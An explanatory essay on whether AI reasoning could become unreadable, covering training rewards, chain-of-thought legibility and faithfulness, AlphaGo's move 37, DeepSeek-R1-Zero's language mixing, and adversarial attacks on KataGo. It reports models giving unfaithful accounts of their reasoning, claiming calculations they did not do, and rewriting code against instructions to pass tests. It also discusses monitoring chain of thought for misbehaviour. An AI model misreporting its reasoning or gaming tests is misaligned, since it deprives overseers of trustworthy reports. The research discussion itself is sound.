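# Could the reasoning that AI systems learn become incomprehensible to people?

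## What it would mean for a machine's reasoning to be incomprehensible

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its core is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose outcome depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, by running the network on examples and nudging each weight in the direction that would have improved the network's score. Many current models are reasoning models, which their developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. A chain of thought is text that a model writes for itself while working towards an answer.

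People can read a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, recommends that developers monitor this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that it might not stay readable. Two earlier systems lend some support to this concern. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any human games, played moves that experts could not at first explain. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mixed English and Chinese in reasoning that was hard to follow. The two systems were incomprehensible in somewhat different senses.

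### What each stage of training rewards

A language model encounters sums such as 36 + 59 in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text written mostly by people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model underlying DeepSeek's reasoning systems was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Each prediction is scored by the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a school worksheet reads "36 + 59 = 95" and the model gave "95" a probability of 0.9, it loses about 0.1 points; at a probability of 0.01 it loses 4.6. Pretraining therefore rewards the model for matching the text even when the text is wrong, so if a worksheet misprints the answer as "85", the model is rewarded for predicting "85". The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Verma's practitioner's handbook, *What Broke & Why* (2026),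 gives the example of a base model that follows a question about the capital of France with more quiz questions about capitals.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both train a model to make the given tokens more probable, as *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) points out. In supervised fine-tuning, those tokens come from chosen example answers. Suppose the example for 36 + 59 runs "6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; the answer is 95". Every token has its own term in the score, so the word "carry" counts as well as the number 95. A model inclined to add 60 and subtract 1 will tend to stop doing so, though that method is just as good. Imitation keeps the wording human as long as people write the examples. Verma argues that it also limits how good the model can get, because a perfect imitator is only as good as the demonstrator.

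Outcome-based reinforcement learning does away with the example. The model makes its own attempts, a program compares each final answer with 95, and the attempt earns 1 or 0. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failures less so. DeepSeek's version compares attempts at the same question in groups of 16. The push on each attempt is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. With a group of only four, the sum might go like this:

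| Attempt | Answer | Does imitating the carrying example favour it? | Outcome reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | 95 | Yes | 1 | +0.58 |
| 36 + 60 = 96, less 1 | 95 | No | 1 | +0.58 |
| 个位 15, carry 1, 十位 9 | 95 | No | 1 | +0.58 |
| 6 + 9 = 15, write 5; 3 + 5 = 8 | 85 | Largely, up to the forgotten carry | 0 | −1.73 |

Training reinforces the three correct attempts equally, even though one of them switches between Chinese and English (the Chinese words mean "units" and "tens"). It discourages the attempt that is tidy but contains a mistake.

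Wording can still matter here, but only through its effect on the answer. If writing "carry 1" makes the correct answer, 95, more likely, attempts that include it will succeed more often, and training will make the model write it more often. A phrase that doesn't affect the answer appears in both right and wrong attempts, so training makes it more likely after some attempts and less likely after others. Over many attempts these changes roughly cancel, and the phrase may persist, disappear or change its use by chance. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to the network's internal numbers in this respect, because training shapes both only through what they contribute to a rewarded answer.

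*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this indifference in computer code. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights to repair faulty Python programs and rewarded it when the repaired program passed its tests. They instructed the model to correct the code and not to rewrite everything from scratch, but it learned to rewrite everything anyway, because a rewrite that passed the tests earned the same reward as a small correction. A copy fine-tuned on human repairs made small, human-looking edits but often left the bug in place. The experiment concerns finished programs, so it supports the point about chains of thought only by analogy, though the reward works the same way in both cases.

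The table slightly simplifies how models are trained. DeepSeek added a reward for putting the reasoning between two markers, which constrains where the reasoning goes but not its content. Many developers also tune their models to people's preferences among answers, which can affect how the models write. Most important, reinforcement learning needs successful attempts to reinforce. In Verma's first training run, the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model never produced one. A language model's early successes have to come from habits it has already learned from human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with no habits learned from people.

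### The result, the text and the computation

A reader may not understand a machine's result, such as a move in a game or a proof. The reader may also be unable to follow the chain of thought that led to it. Or the reader may not understand the computation inside the network, which is the arithmetic on its weights that produced every token of the text.

A model's chain of thought is separate from its internal computation, but the two depend on each other. In the usual design of language model, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how many steps in a row the network can take before it writes something. On hard problems that need a longer calculation, some of the reasoning must therefore appear in the text. Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, compares the chain of thought to a schoolchild's scratch paper, because a child who writes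 a number down no longer has to hold it in mind. Much more of the reasoning happens inside the network between tokens, and some answers need no written steps at all.

Any of these can be clear while another is obscure. Anyone can check the result of the third attempt in the table, but a reader who doesn't know Chinese cannot fully follow its text. In a long proof, a patient reader or a proof-checking program may confirm every line while mathematicians still cannot explain why the theorem should be true.

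A model's computation can be understandable even when there is no text to read. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) examined three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The models add two numbers by combining angles, much like adding hours on a clock face. *A geometric calculator*, from Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (the study of what a neural network computes internally), describes a related mechanism. To add 6 and 8, the network finds the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. It finds them in parallel and represents each as a position on a separate circle. The positions on all the network's circles together identify 14. Few people would add this way, but the method is easy to follow once it has been explained.

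### Legible text and faithful text

Reasoning text is legible if a competent reader can follow it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility from 0, for gibberish or text entirely in a language other than the question's, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. Confused or mistaken reasoning can score 4 if the reader can see what the confusion is. They score coverage, whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the answer, separately because clear text may leave out the difficult part.

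The researchers had a language model grade chains of thought from five reasoning models, using only hard problems that the models had solved. Average legibility ranged from 97 to nearly 100 percent of the maximum. The grader's scores fell sharply when the researchers scrambled or encoded the text, as they should, but the grader was still a substitute for a human reader. On a similar measure, *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reported that training for correct answers alone lowered legibility by 2.1 points. One would expect a drop when the reward doesn't depend on legibility, though the text was still far from gibberish.

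Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, which is a separate question from whether people can read it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An explanation that people can't read at least makes them wary.

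Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates roughly how large the total is, the other works out its last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. Yet when someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the school method of carrying the 1, which is easy to understand but isn't the method it used. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), this is likely because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide.

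Claude gave that account after the fact, so it is not strictly a chain of thought. Anthropic found similar problems in reasoning that Claude wrote before its answer. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. This is weaker evidence than the addition case because their method captures only part of the computation. When Claude was also given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. In a simpler problem that required the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched what the researchers saw inside the network.

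Faithfulness is much harder to measure than legibility. Emmons and colleagues hold that nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can yet read a network's whole computation as a process of reasoning. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that used the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier tests of this kind in which a Claude model mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, the more readable successor to R1-Zero, did so 39 percent of the time. Emmons and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a legibility score of 99 percent. The tests differ too much to compare the numbers directly, but text can evidently be easy to read and still leave out something that shaped the answer.

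Another test is to cut the chain of thought short. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, stopped the reasoning at successive points, made the model answer at once, and measured how far the probability of its final answer had shifted. If the probability barely moves even when most of the text is missing, the text had little effect on the answer. They applied outcome-based training to a model of 3 billion weights on 40 tasks, and on 18 of them the measure ended below 0.1, which is close to no dependence. Where the reasoning ended up both unused and uninformative, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. These were therefore largely tasks that did not need written reasoning, and the result is a poor guide to problems that do. Yu and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which the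 answer depends heavily on the text but the text is too vague for anyone else to check.

### How strong a claim

Calling machine reasoning incomprehensible may mean only that nobody has understood it yet. AlphaGo Zero's moves were incomprehensible in this sense when experts first saw them. A chain of thought in Chinese is also incomprehensible in this sense, more trivially, to an English reader who has not yet found a translator, even though it would score 0 for legibility on the scale above.

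A stronger claim is that people can understand the reasoning only with long study or special tools. Claude's method of addition fits this description. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to make sense of what they saw on a prompt of a few dozen words, and they saw only a fraction of the computation. At that rate, understanding a chain of thought thousands of words long would be impractical, even if it is possible in principle. Better tools would make this faster. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, compares the situation to neuroscience and says that researchers can explain small mechanisms within a network, but "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand". This comparison describes what researchers understand now and is not an argument that the difficulty is permanent.

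The strongest claim is that people could never understand some machine reasoning, however long they studied it and whatever tools they had. Korbak and colleagues come close to this claim when they say that a model might give its tokens meanings that people can't decode. They call this imaginable, but think that current models mostly use words much as people do. The claim would be hard to establish. If people failed for ten years to understand a piece of reasoning, it could still just be very difficult, whereas one good explanation would refute the claim for that case. The word "understand" is also ambiguous. A person might be able to check each of a million steps without ever holding the whole argument in mind at once, and people will disagree about whether that counts as understanding.

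There are three broad views about where outcome-based training will lead. One is that models will stop reasoning in human language, because rewarding right answers doesn't keep words in their ordinary use. Another, which *The unintelligibility is ours* defends, is that their reasoning will stay readable, because models start from human text and reasoning in strange text is usually less efficient. The third is that their reasoning will become strange but teachable, so that people can learn to follow it even where they could not have invented it.

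## AlphaGo Zero's play and what people learned from it

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones stay in place unless the opponent surrounds and captures them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The game has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. Over many centuries, human players built up advice about which shapes and sequences are good. AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned to play without this advice.

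### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, built the program around a single neural network. The network takes a board position and its recent history and produces two outputs. One, p, assigns a probability to every possible move. The other, v, is a number that forecasts the result, where 1 means a certain win for the player about to move and −1 a certain loss. Training begins with random weights, so neither output is useful at first.

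The program runs a tree search before each move instead of simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search explores 1,600 possible continuations in about 0.4 seconds. At each step of a continuation, it picks the move with the highest total of Q and U. Q is the average forecast for the positions that the search has reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. For example, a move with a probability of 0.6 that the search has tried 100 times gets a bonus proportional to 0.6/101, or about 0.006. A move with a probability of 0.1 that it has tried only 5 times gets a bonus proportional to 0.1/6, or about 0.017. If both have the same average forecast, the search tries the second move next. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network evaluates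 it, and the search includes the result in the averages of all the moves that led there.

The program then converts the number of times the search tried each move into a new list of probabilities, π. Suppose only two moves, A and B, are worth considering, and the network gave A 0.6 and B 0.4. If the search tries A 400 times and B 1,200 times, π gives A 0.25 and B 0.75. Because the search has looked ahead, its choice is usually stronger than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends. The rules of Go then determine the result, z, which is 1 for the winner's positions and −1 for the loser's.

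Each position from the game is now a training example with two targets, π and z. Training changes the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a bad forecast. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The middle term penalises the network for assigning different probabilities from the search. For moves A and B it is −(0.25 log 0.6 + 0.75 log 0.4), about 0.81. Its minimum, 0.56, is reached when the network's probabilities match the search's. Pretraining uses the same kind of logarithmic score for text, but its target is something a person wrote, not the result of the program's own search. The last term discourages large weights, so that the network doesn't merely memorise its games. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better targets.

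AlphaGo Zero's first training run took about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for about 40 days on 29 million games, and it beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and had some hand-designed features.

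Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from its search. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning 75 percent of games, the full program scored 5,185. The network alone scored 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015. The search was fairly easy to inspect, because the continuations it tried were sequences of Go moves, but the network's evaluation of the positions they led to was obscure.

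### How its play differed from human play

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it after training for less than 24 hours. They took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning "a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play". The result is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because professionals make mistakes, and a stronger player will choose different moves in those positions even if it has much the same strategy.

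Go players learn standard sequences of moves for the corners, known as joseki, which leave both sides with a fair share. AlphaGo Zero discovered several common human joseki during training and then dropped some of them. After 47 hours, the joseki it played most was one that professionals also play often, but it later switched to a previously unknown variation. It also learned some things in an unusual order. Human beginners learn very early about ladders, in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it, in a zigzag that may cross the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned about ladders only much later in training. A plausible reason is that a person sees the repeating pattern and can skip to the end, whereas a tree search has to follow the zigzag move by move.

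For the most part, though, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered ideas that people already had. After three hours of training it was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games involved influence, territory and the survival of groups, and it went on to find most of the other concepts in Go textbooks. Because it learned without human examples, this overlap suggests that many human concepts in Go reflect the game itself and not just human habits.

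### Move 37

The earlier AlphaGo Lee played the most famous strange move in computer Go, move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol on 10 March 2016, though the move is often associated with AlphaGo Zero. Hassabis (2026) recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo Lee first learned from the games of human experts before it played against itself.

*The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a report from the match by Cade Metz of *Wired*. AlphaGo turned away from a group of stones in the lower half of the board and played just beneath a lone white stone elsewhere. The commentators could not tell whether the move was any good, and Fan Hui said, "It's not a human move."

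After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. The figure came from one of AlphaGo's own networks, which had been trained to predict human experts' moves. Further training through self-play had led the program to rate the move much more highly than this estimate would suggest. AlphaGo Zero could not have produced such a figure, because it had no network trained on human games. Google also gave odds of 1 in 10,000 for Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won, and this suggests that a move can be that improbable and still be within a human player's reach.

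Experts came to understand move 37 after it was played. It was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Players had learned to avoid playing one on the fifth line because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the fourth. A professional quoted by Google Arts & Culture said that the move "goes against all conventional teaching". According to Hassabis, professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

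Hassabis calls this incredible foresight. He explains what the stone turned out to be good for, but not quite why the program chose it. AlphaGo may not have foreseen the later fighting in any detail, because a network trained to predict winners can learn that a certain kind of position tends to win without computing how. In the previous section's terms, the move was incomprehensible only in the weakest sense, that nobody had understood it yet.

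### How professional play changed

Lee Sedol said after the match that AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right. Other professionals had the same doubt. DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, but players could investigate with strong public programs that began to appear in 2017. These include KataGo, which is free and learns from self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they compared the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after KataGo's. If KataGo's move would give a 55 percent chance and the human's gives 52 percent, the human's move scores 97, which is 100 minus the 3-point difference. Average quality changed little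 for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

The study also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in its records had played before. These new moves began to come earlier in the game and got better. Before the AI programs, a new move scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on average. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points, because new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. The study has no comparison group of players without access to AI, but the timing makes AI the most likely cause.

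Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had improved by memorising KataGo's choices without understanding them. About 40 percent of the human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the remaining moves also improved. So did moves played after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendations, which would take a player out of any memorised sequence. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99 percent of games differed from every earlier game by move 21. This is good evidence that players learned something general. It doesn't show that they could explain it, since a player may get a better feel for a position by seeing many examples.

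A more serious limitation is that the study covers only the first 60 moves of each game. Ashe argues in *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* that all the improvement occurs in those moves, where players can imitate what they have memorised, and that play in the decisive later stages is no better than before. A reader of the essay suggested instead that AI's ideas about the opening may be the easiest for people to use. Under either explanation, players seem to have learned much less about the middle of the game.

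In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found clearer signs of copying. They studied the first eight moves of corner sequences in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The most popular sequence of the AI period had almost never appeared before 2017, but its share soon reached 18.7 percent. The four most common sequences had together made up about 8 to 13 percent of the total, and their share rose to as much as 37 percent. The sum of the squared shares, a measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular sequences to 20. Players also spent less time on these opening moves and more on later ones, which suggests that they had prepared the openings before the game.

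This is compatible with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues report, because players can abandon the old sequences and converge on the same new ones. The convergence was strongest among the best players. In 2021 the ten most popular sequences made up 66.8 percent of those used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues attribute this difference to skill, arguing that AI gives no reasons for its moves, so players need great skill to work out what the moves mean and how to follow them up. That is plausible, but the data are also consistent with the best players simply memorising more.

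Later play has changed too, though it is harder to say whether it has improved. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the outcome in each part of the board depends on the others during the first 200 moves. The measure is high when a single move can affect several unsettled groups. Professional games scored higher after 2016 than before, close to the level of a strong AI program, which suggests that players now leave more fights unresolved. But human error rates rose as the fights accumulated, while those of the AI programs in the study seemed to stay low. Professionals are apparently willing to enter the kind of position common in AI play, even though they can't handle it as well as the programs do.

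The increase also began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's match. Cerioli and colleagues point out that an earlier generation of Go programs was emerging then. But programs of that type reached only strong amateur level, so it isn't obvious what professionals would have learned from them. Some of the change may have had nothing to do with computers.

Live in the Future describes how Shin Jin-seo, who rose to first place in the world rankings around 2020, learns from KataGo. Every morning he looks at its suggested move and rearranges the stones to find out why it is good. His moves match the AI's 37.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 percent for professionals. KataGo doesn't explain its moves in words, but players can test as many alternatives as they like by moving a stone and seeing how it responds. Researchers have since tried a more deliberate approach in chess,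 extracting concepts from AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, and teaching them to grandmasters.

### Strange moves that were mistakes

A superhuman program's odd moves don't always have a deep reason, although move 37 made it tempting to assume they do. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network, but had no access to the weights. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

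The adversary won 97 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo explored 4,096 continuations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. With ten million continuations, which can take more than an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72 percent of the time. Yet the adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before KataGo loses the group.

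People can understand and exploit this weakness. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional could expect to beat anyone. Other players have used the same strategy against several other leading programs.

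KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. This stopped the original adversary, but not a retrained one. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence and two others, and trained new attackers against each:

| Defence | Continuations explored per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None (KataGo in 2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
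| Adding hand-picked ring positions to KataGo's training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different network design (a vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but none removed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only itself may rarely encounter large rings, and so never learn to judge them correctly. Human games might not have helped much, since rings are rare there too, but a human novice can learn the danger from a brief explanation. Nobody outside DeepMind can run these attacks on AlphaGo Zero, but it learned in a similar way. Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack that won 65 percent of games against a replica of AlphaZero with a moderate amount of search.

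Another of the new attackers induced KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. The move had no hidden purpose, though an observer who remembered move 37 might well have looked for one. Both moves were unfamiliar, and it took the rest of each game to show that move 37 was brilliant and KataGo's move was a blunder. A move's strangeness is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that a machine has found something people can't see.

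### What carries over to language models

Like AlphaGo Zero's training, outcome-based training of language models doesn't reward resembling a person. AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences are an example of what can result.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, language models start with habits from human text, and this is true even of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. AlphaGo Lee is a closer precedent because it also began by imitating people. Its move 37 suggests that a system that starts this way can still make choices that experts find baffling. But the network that had learned from human games continued to influence which moves AlphaGo Lee considered, and human text may restrain language models in a similar way.

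DeepMind also built Go's fixed rules and a scoring method into AlphaGo Zero, so the program could work out the exact consequences of any sequence of moves. Its search could also supply an improved training target for every move. A language model in outcome-based training gets only one reward for a whole chain of thought, so it has to find an unfamiliar method by chance, without a target for each step. This probably makes it harder for the model to move far from human habits.

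Every game of Go also has a definite winner. Some tasks for language models come close to this, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. For a legal argument or a piece of advice, someone has to judge whether the answer is good, and if they can't follow the reasoning, they may reward a mistake. KataGo still made errors after millions of games with a perfectly reliable scoring rule, so we should expect at least as many where the scoring is doubtful.

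Finally, people struggled to understand AlphaGo Zero's moves and the computation behind them, but it had no chain of thought that could become unreadable. A model that writes one could gradually come to use words in a different sense. Go offers no precedent for this, because a stone on a given point means the same thing to a person and a program.

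## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its mixed-language reasoning

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, DeepSeek-R1-Zero writes out its reasoning, so people can see what happens to a chain of thought when training rewards only the final answer. DeepSeek published it in January 2025 alongside R1, its more readable successor. R1-Zero soon became known for reasoning that was hard to follow, but there is less evidence about how often this happened, and how badly, than its reputation suggests.

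### Training without examples to imitate

DeepSeek's researchers made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. They explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that they skipped supervised fine-tuning because they expected human-defined patterns of reasoning to limit what the model could discover.

The base model had still learned from a great deal of human reasoning. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the *Nature* version of the paper, describes the pretraining text as web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, with substantial mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may also have picked up habits from other AI systems.

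For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek assembled tens of thousands of questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, all in Chinese or English. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. In a short instruction, DeepSeek told the model to reason before answering and to mark off the reasoning and the answer with separate pairs of markers, but did not specify how to reason or in which language.

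Each attempt could earn two rewards of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers. DeepSeek assigned both by fixed rules rather than with a neural network, because in long training runs a model tends to find outputs that such a network wrongly rewards.

The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), where "policy" means the model considered as something that chooses outputs. For each question, the model makes a group of G attempts, and attempt i earns a total reward rᵢ. Training changes the model's weights, θ, to increase the average over many questions of

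J(θ) = (1/G) Σᵢ [ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − βDᵢ ]

where

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

A is the push on each attempt described earlier. Suppose each reward is worth 1 and the model makes four attempts at 17 × 24, which is 408:

| Attempt | Accuracy reward | Format reward | Total | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408, with the markers | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
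| 408, without the markers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 398, with the markers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 398, without the markers | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean score is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Training makes the correct, marked attempt more likely and the wrong, unmarked one less likely. Once the model always uses the markers, attempts differ in score only by whether they are correct.

The ratio ρ is the probability the current model assigns to an attempt divided by the probability the model assigned when it wrote the attempt. The clip keeps each change small. Suppose ε is 0.2 and training has already made the correct, marked attempt 1.3 times as probable. Without the clip, its term would be 1.3 × 1.41, or 1.83. The clip caps it at 1.2 × 1.41, or 1.69, so raising the probability further does not increase the term.

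D penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. It equals x − log x − 1, where x is the reference copy's probability for the attempt divided by the current model's. If an attempt is twice as probable under the current model as under the reference copy, x is 0.5 and D is about 0.19.

This penalty is the only part of the formula that could keep the model's wording close to the text it learned from in pretraining, and it was weak. DeepSeek set β, its weight, to 0.001, so a D of 0.19 gives a penalty of about 0.0002. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so after the first 400 steps the penalty no longer compared R1-Zero with the base model. According to the supplement, the researchers wanted to leave the model room to explore.

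In each of its 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. That makes about 5.3 million attempts, a little more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first run.

In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, points out that training rewards every token in a successful attempt, including those in detours and dead ends. He concludes that it would be a mistake to assume the model has learned a sound process. He also notes that R1-Zero could learn only because its base model already solved some of the problems.

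### What the training achieved

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7 percent. Human competitors averaged 37.8 percent. On a broader set of math problems, the model soon reached 90 to 95 percent accuracy on the easier levels, and its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 percent.

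The reasoning also grew longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent only after step 8,000. DeepSeek's researchers present this as a sign that the model had discovered reflection for itself. But at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, which they say made both length and accuracy jump. The higher limit may explain some of the additional reflection.

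### What DeepSeek reported about readability

DeepSeek's researchers report that R1-Zero had "poor readability" and mixed languages, "occasionally combining English and Chinese within a single chain-of-thought response". They think it may mix languages because its base model was trained on mostly Chinese and English text. The supplement adds that R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". It also describes some output from an intermediate version of R1 as "chaotic and difficult to read". By then, DeepSeek had already started to reward the model for keeping to one language.

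The sample of R1-Zero's reasoning that the researchers highlighted is in English. In it, an intermediate version of the model had to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides, reached a fourth-degree equation and then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", before starting again from the original equation. The interruption is odd, but anyone who knows the algebra can follow the reasoning.

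Better samples of mixing come from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was also trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) includes several. Asked in Chinese to convert a point to polar coordinates, QwQ wrote "因为除法会undefined" ("because the division will be undefined"). In another Chinese answer it wrote "我记得有一个 Pythagorean identity" ("I remember there is a Pythagorean identity"). Chinese appeared in English answers less often. In one English geometry solution, QwQ wrote "the ratio of 相似 triangles" ("the ratio of similar triangles"). It also solved a puzzle about imaginary currencies almost entirely in English before writing "一致的结果是6 Trinkets" ("the consistent result is 6 Trinkets").

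A reader who knows only English would miss parts of these solutions, possibly including an important step. A bilingual reader would have little trouble, because the words keep their ordinary meanings and the mathematics is standard textbook material.

### How often R1-Zero was hard to read

Li and colleagues also counted language switches in R1-Zero's answers to 500 mathematics problems. R1-Zero switched languages on 10.9 percent of the problems when they were in Chinese and on none when they were in English. R1, which DeepSeek had trained to mix languages less, switched on 27.1 percent of the Chinese problems. But R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its tokens in the other language, 0.82 percent compared with R1's 0.38 percent, which suggests that it switched less often but for longer.

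This contradicts DeepSeek's account, and Li and colleagues suggest that their method of generating text may be the reason. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. DeepSeek normally picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, with some adjustment, so an unlikely Chinese word will occasionally appear in an English sentence in DeepSeek's tests but hardly ever in those of Li and colleagues. According to the supplement, greedy decoding also makes long reasoning more repetitive and the results less stable. The count is a useful check on R1-Zero's reputation, but it probably understates the mixing in normal use.

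ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, tested both models soon after their release. In *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), it reported that R1-Zero solved 14 percent of the puzzles and R1 15.8 percent. It found "little to no evidence of incoherence" in R1-Zero's text and concluded that a model doesn't need human examples to reason accurately and legibly in domains where answers are easy to check.

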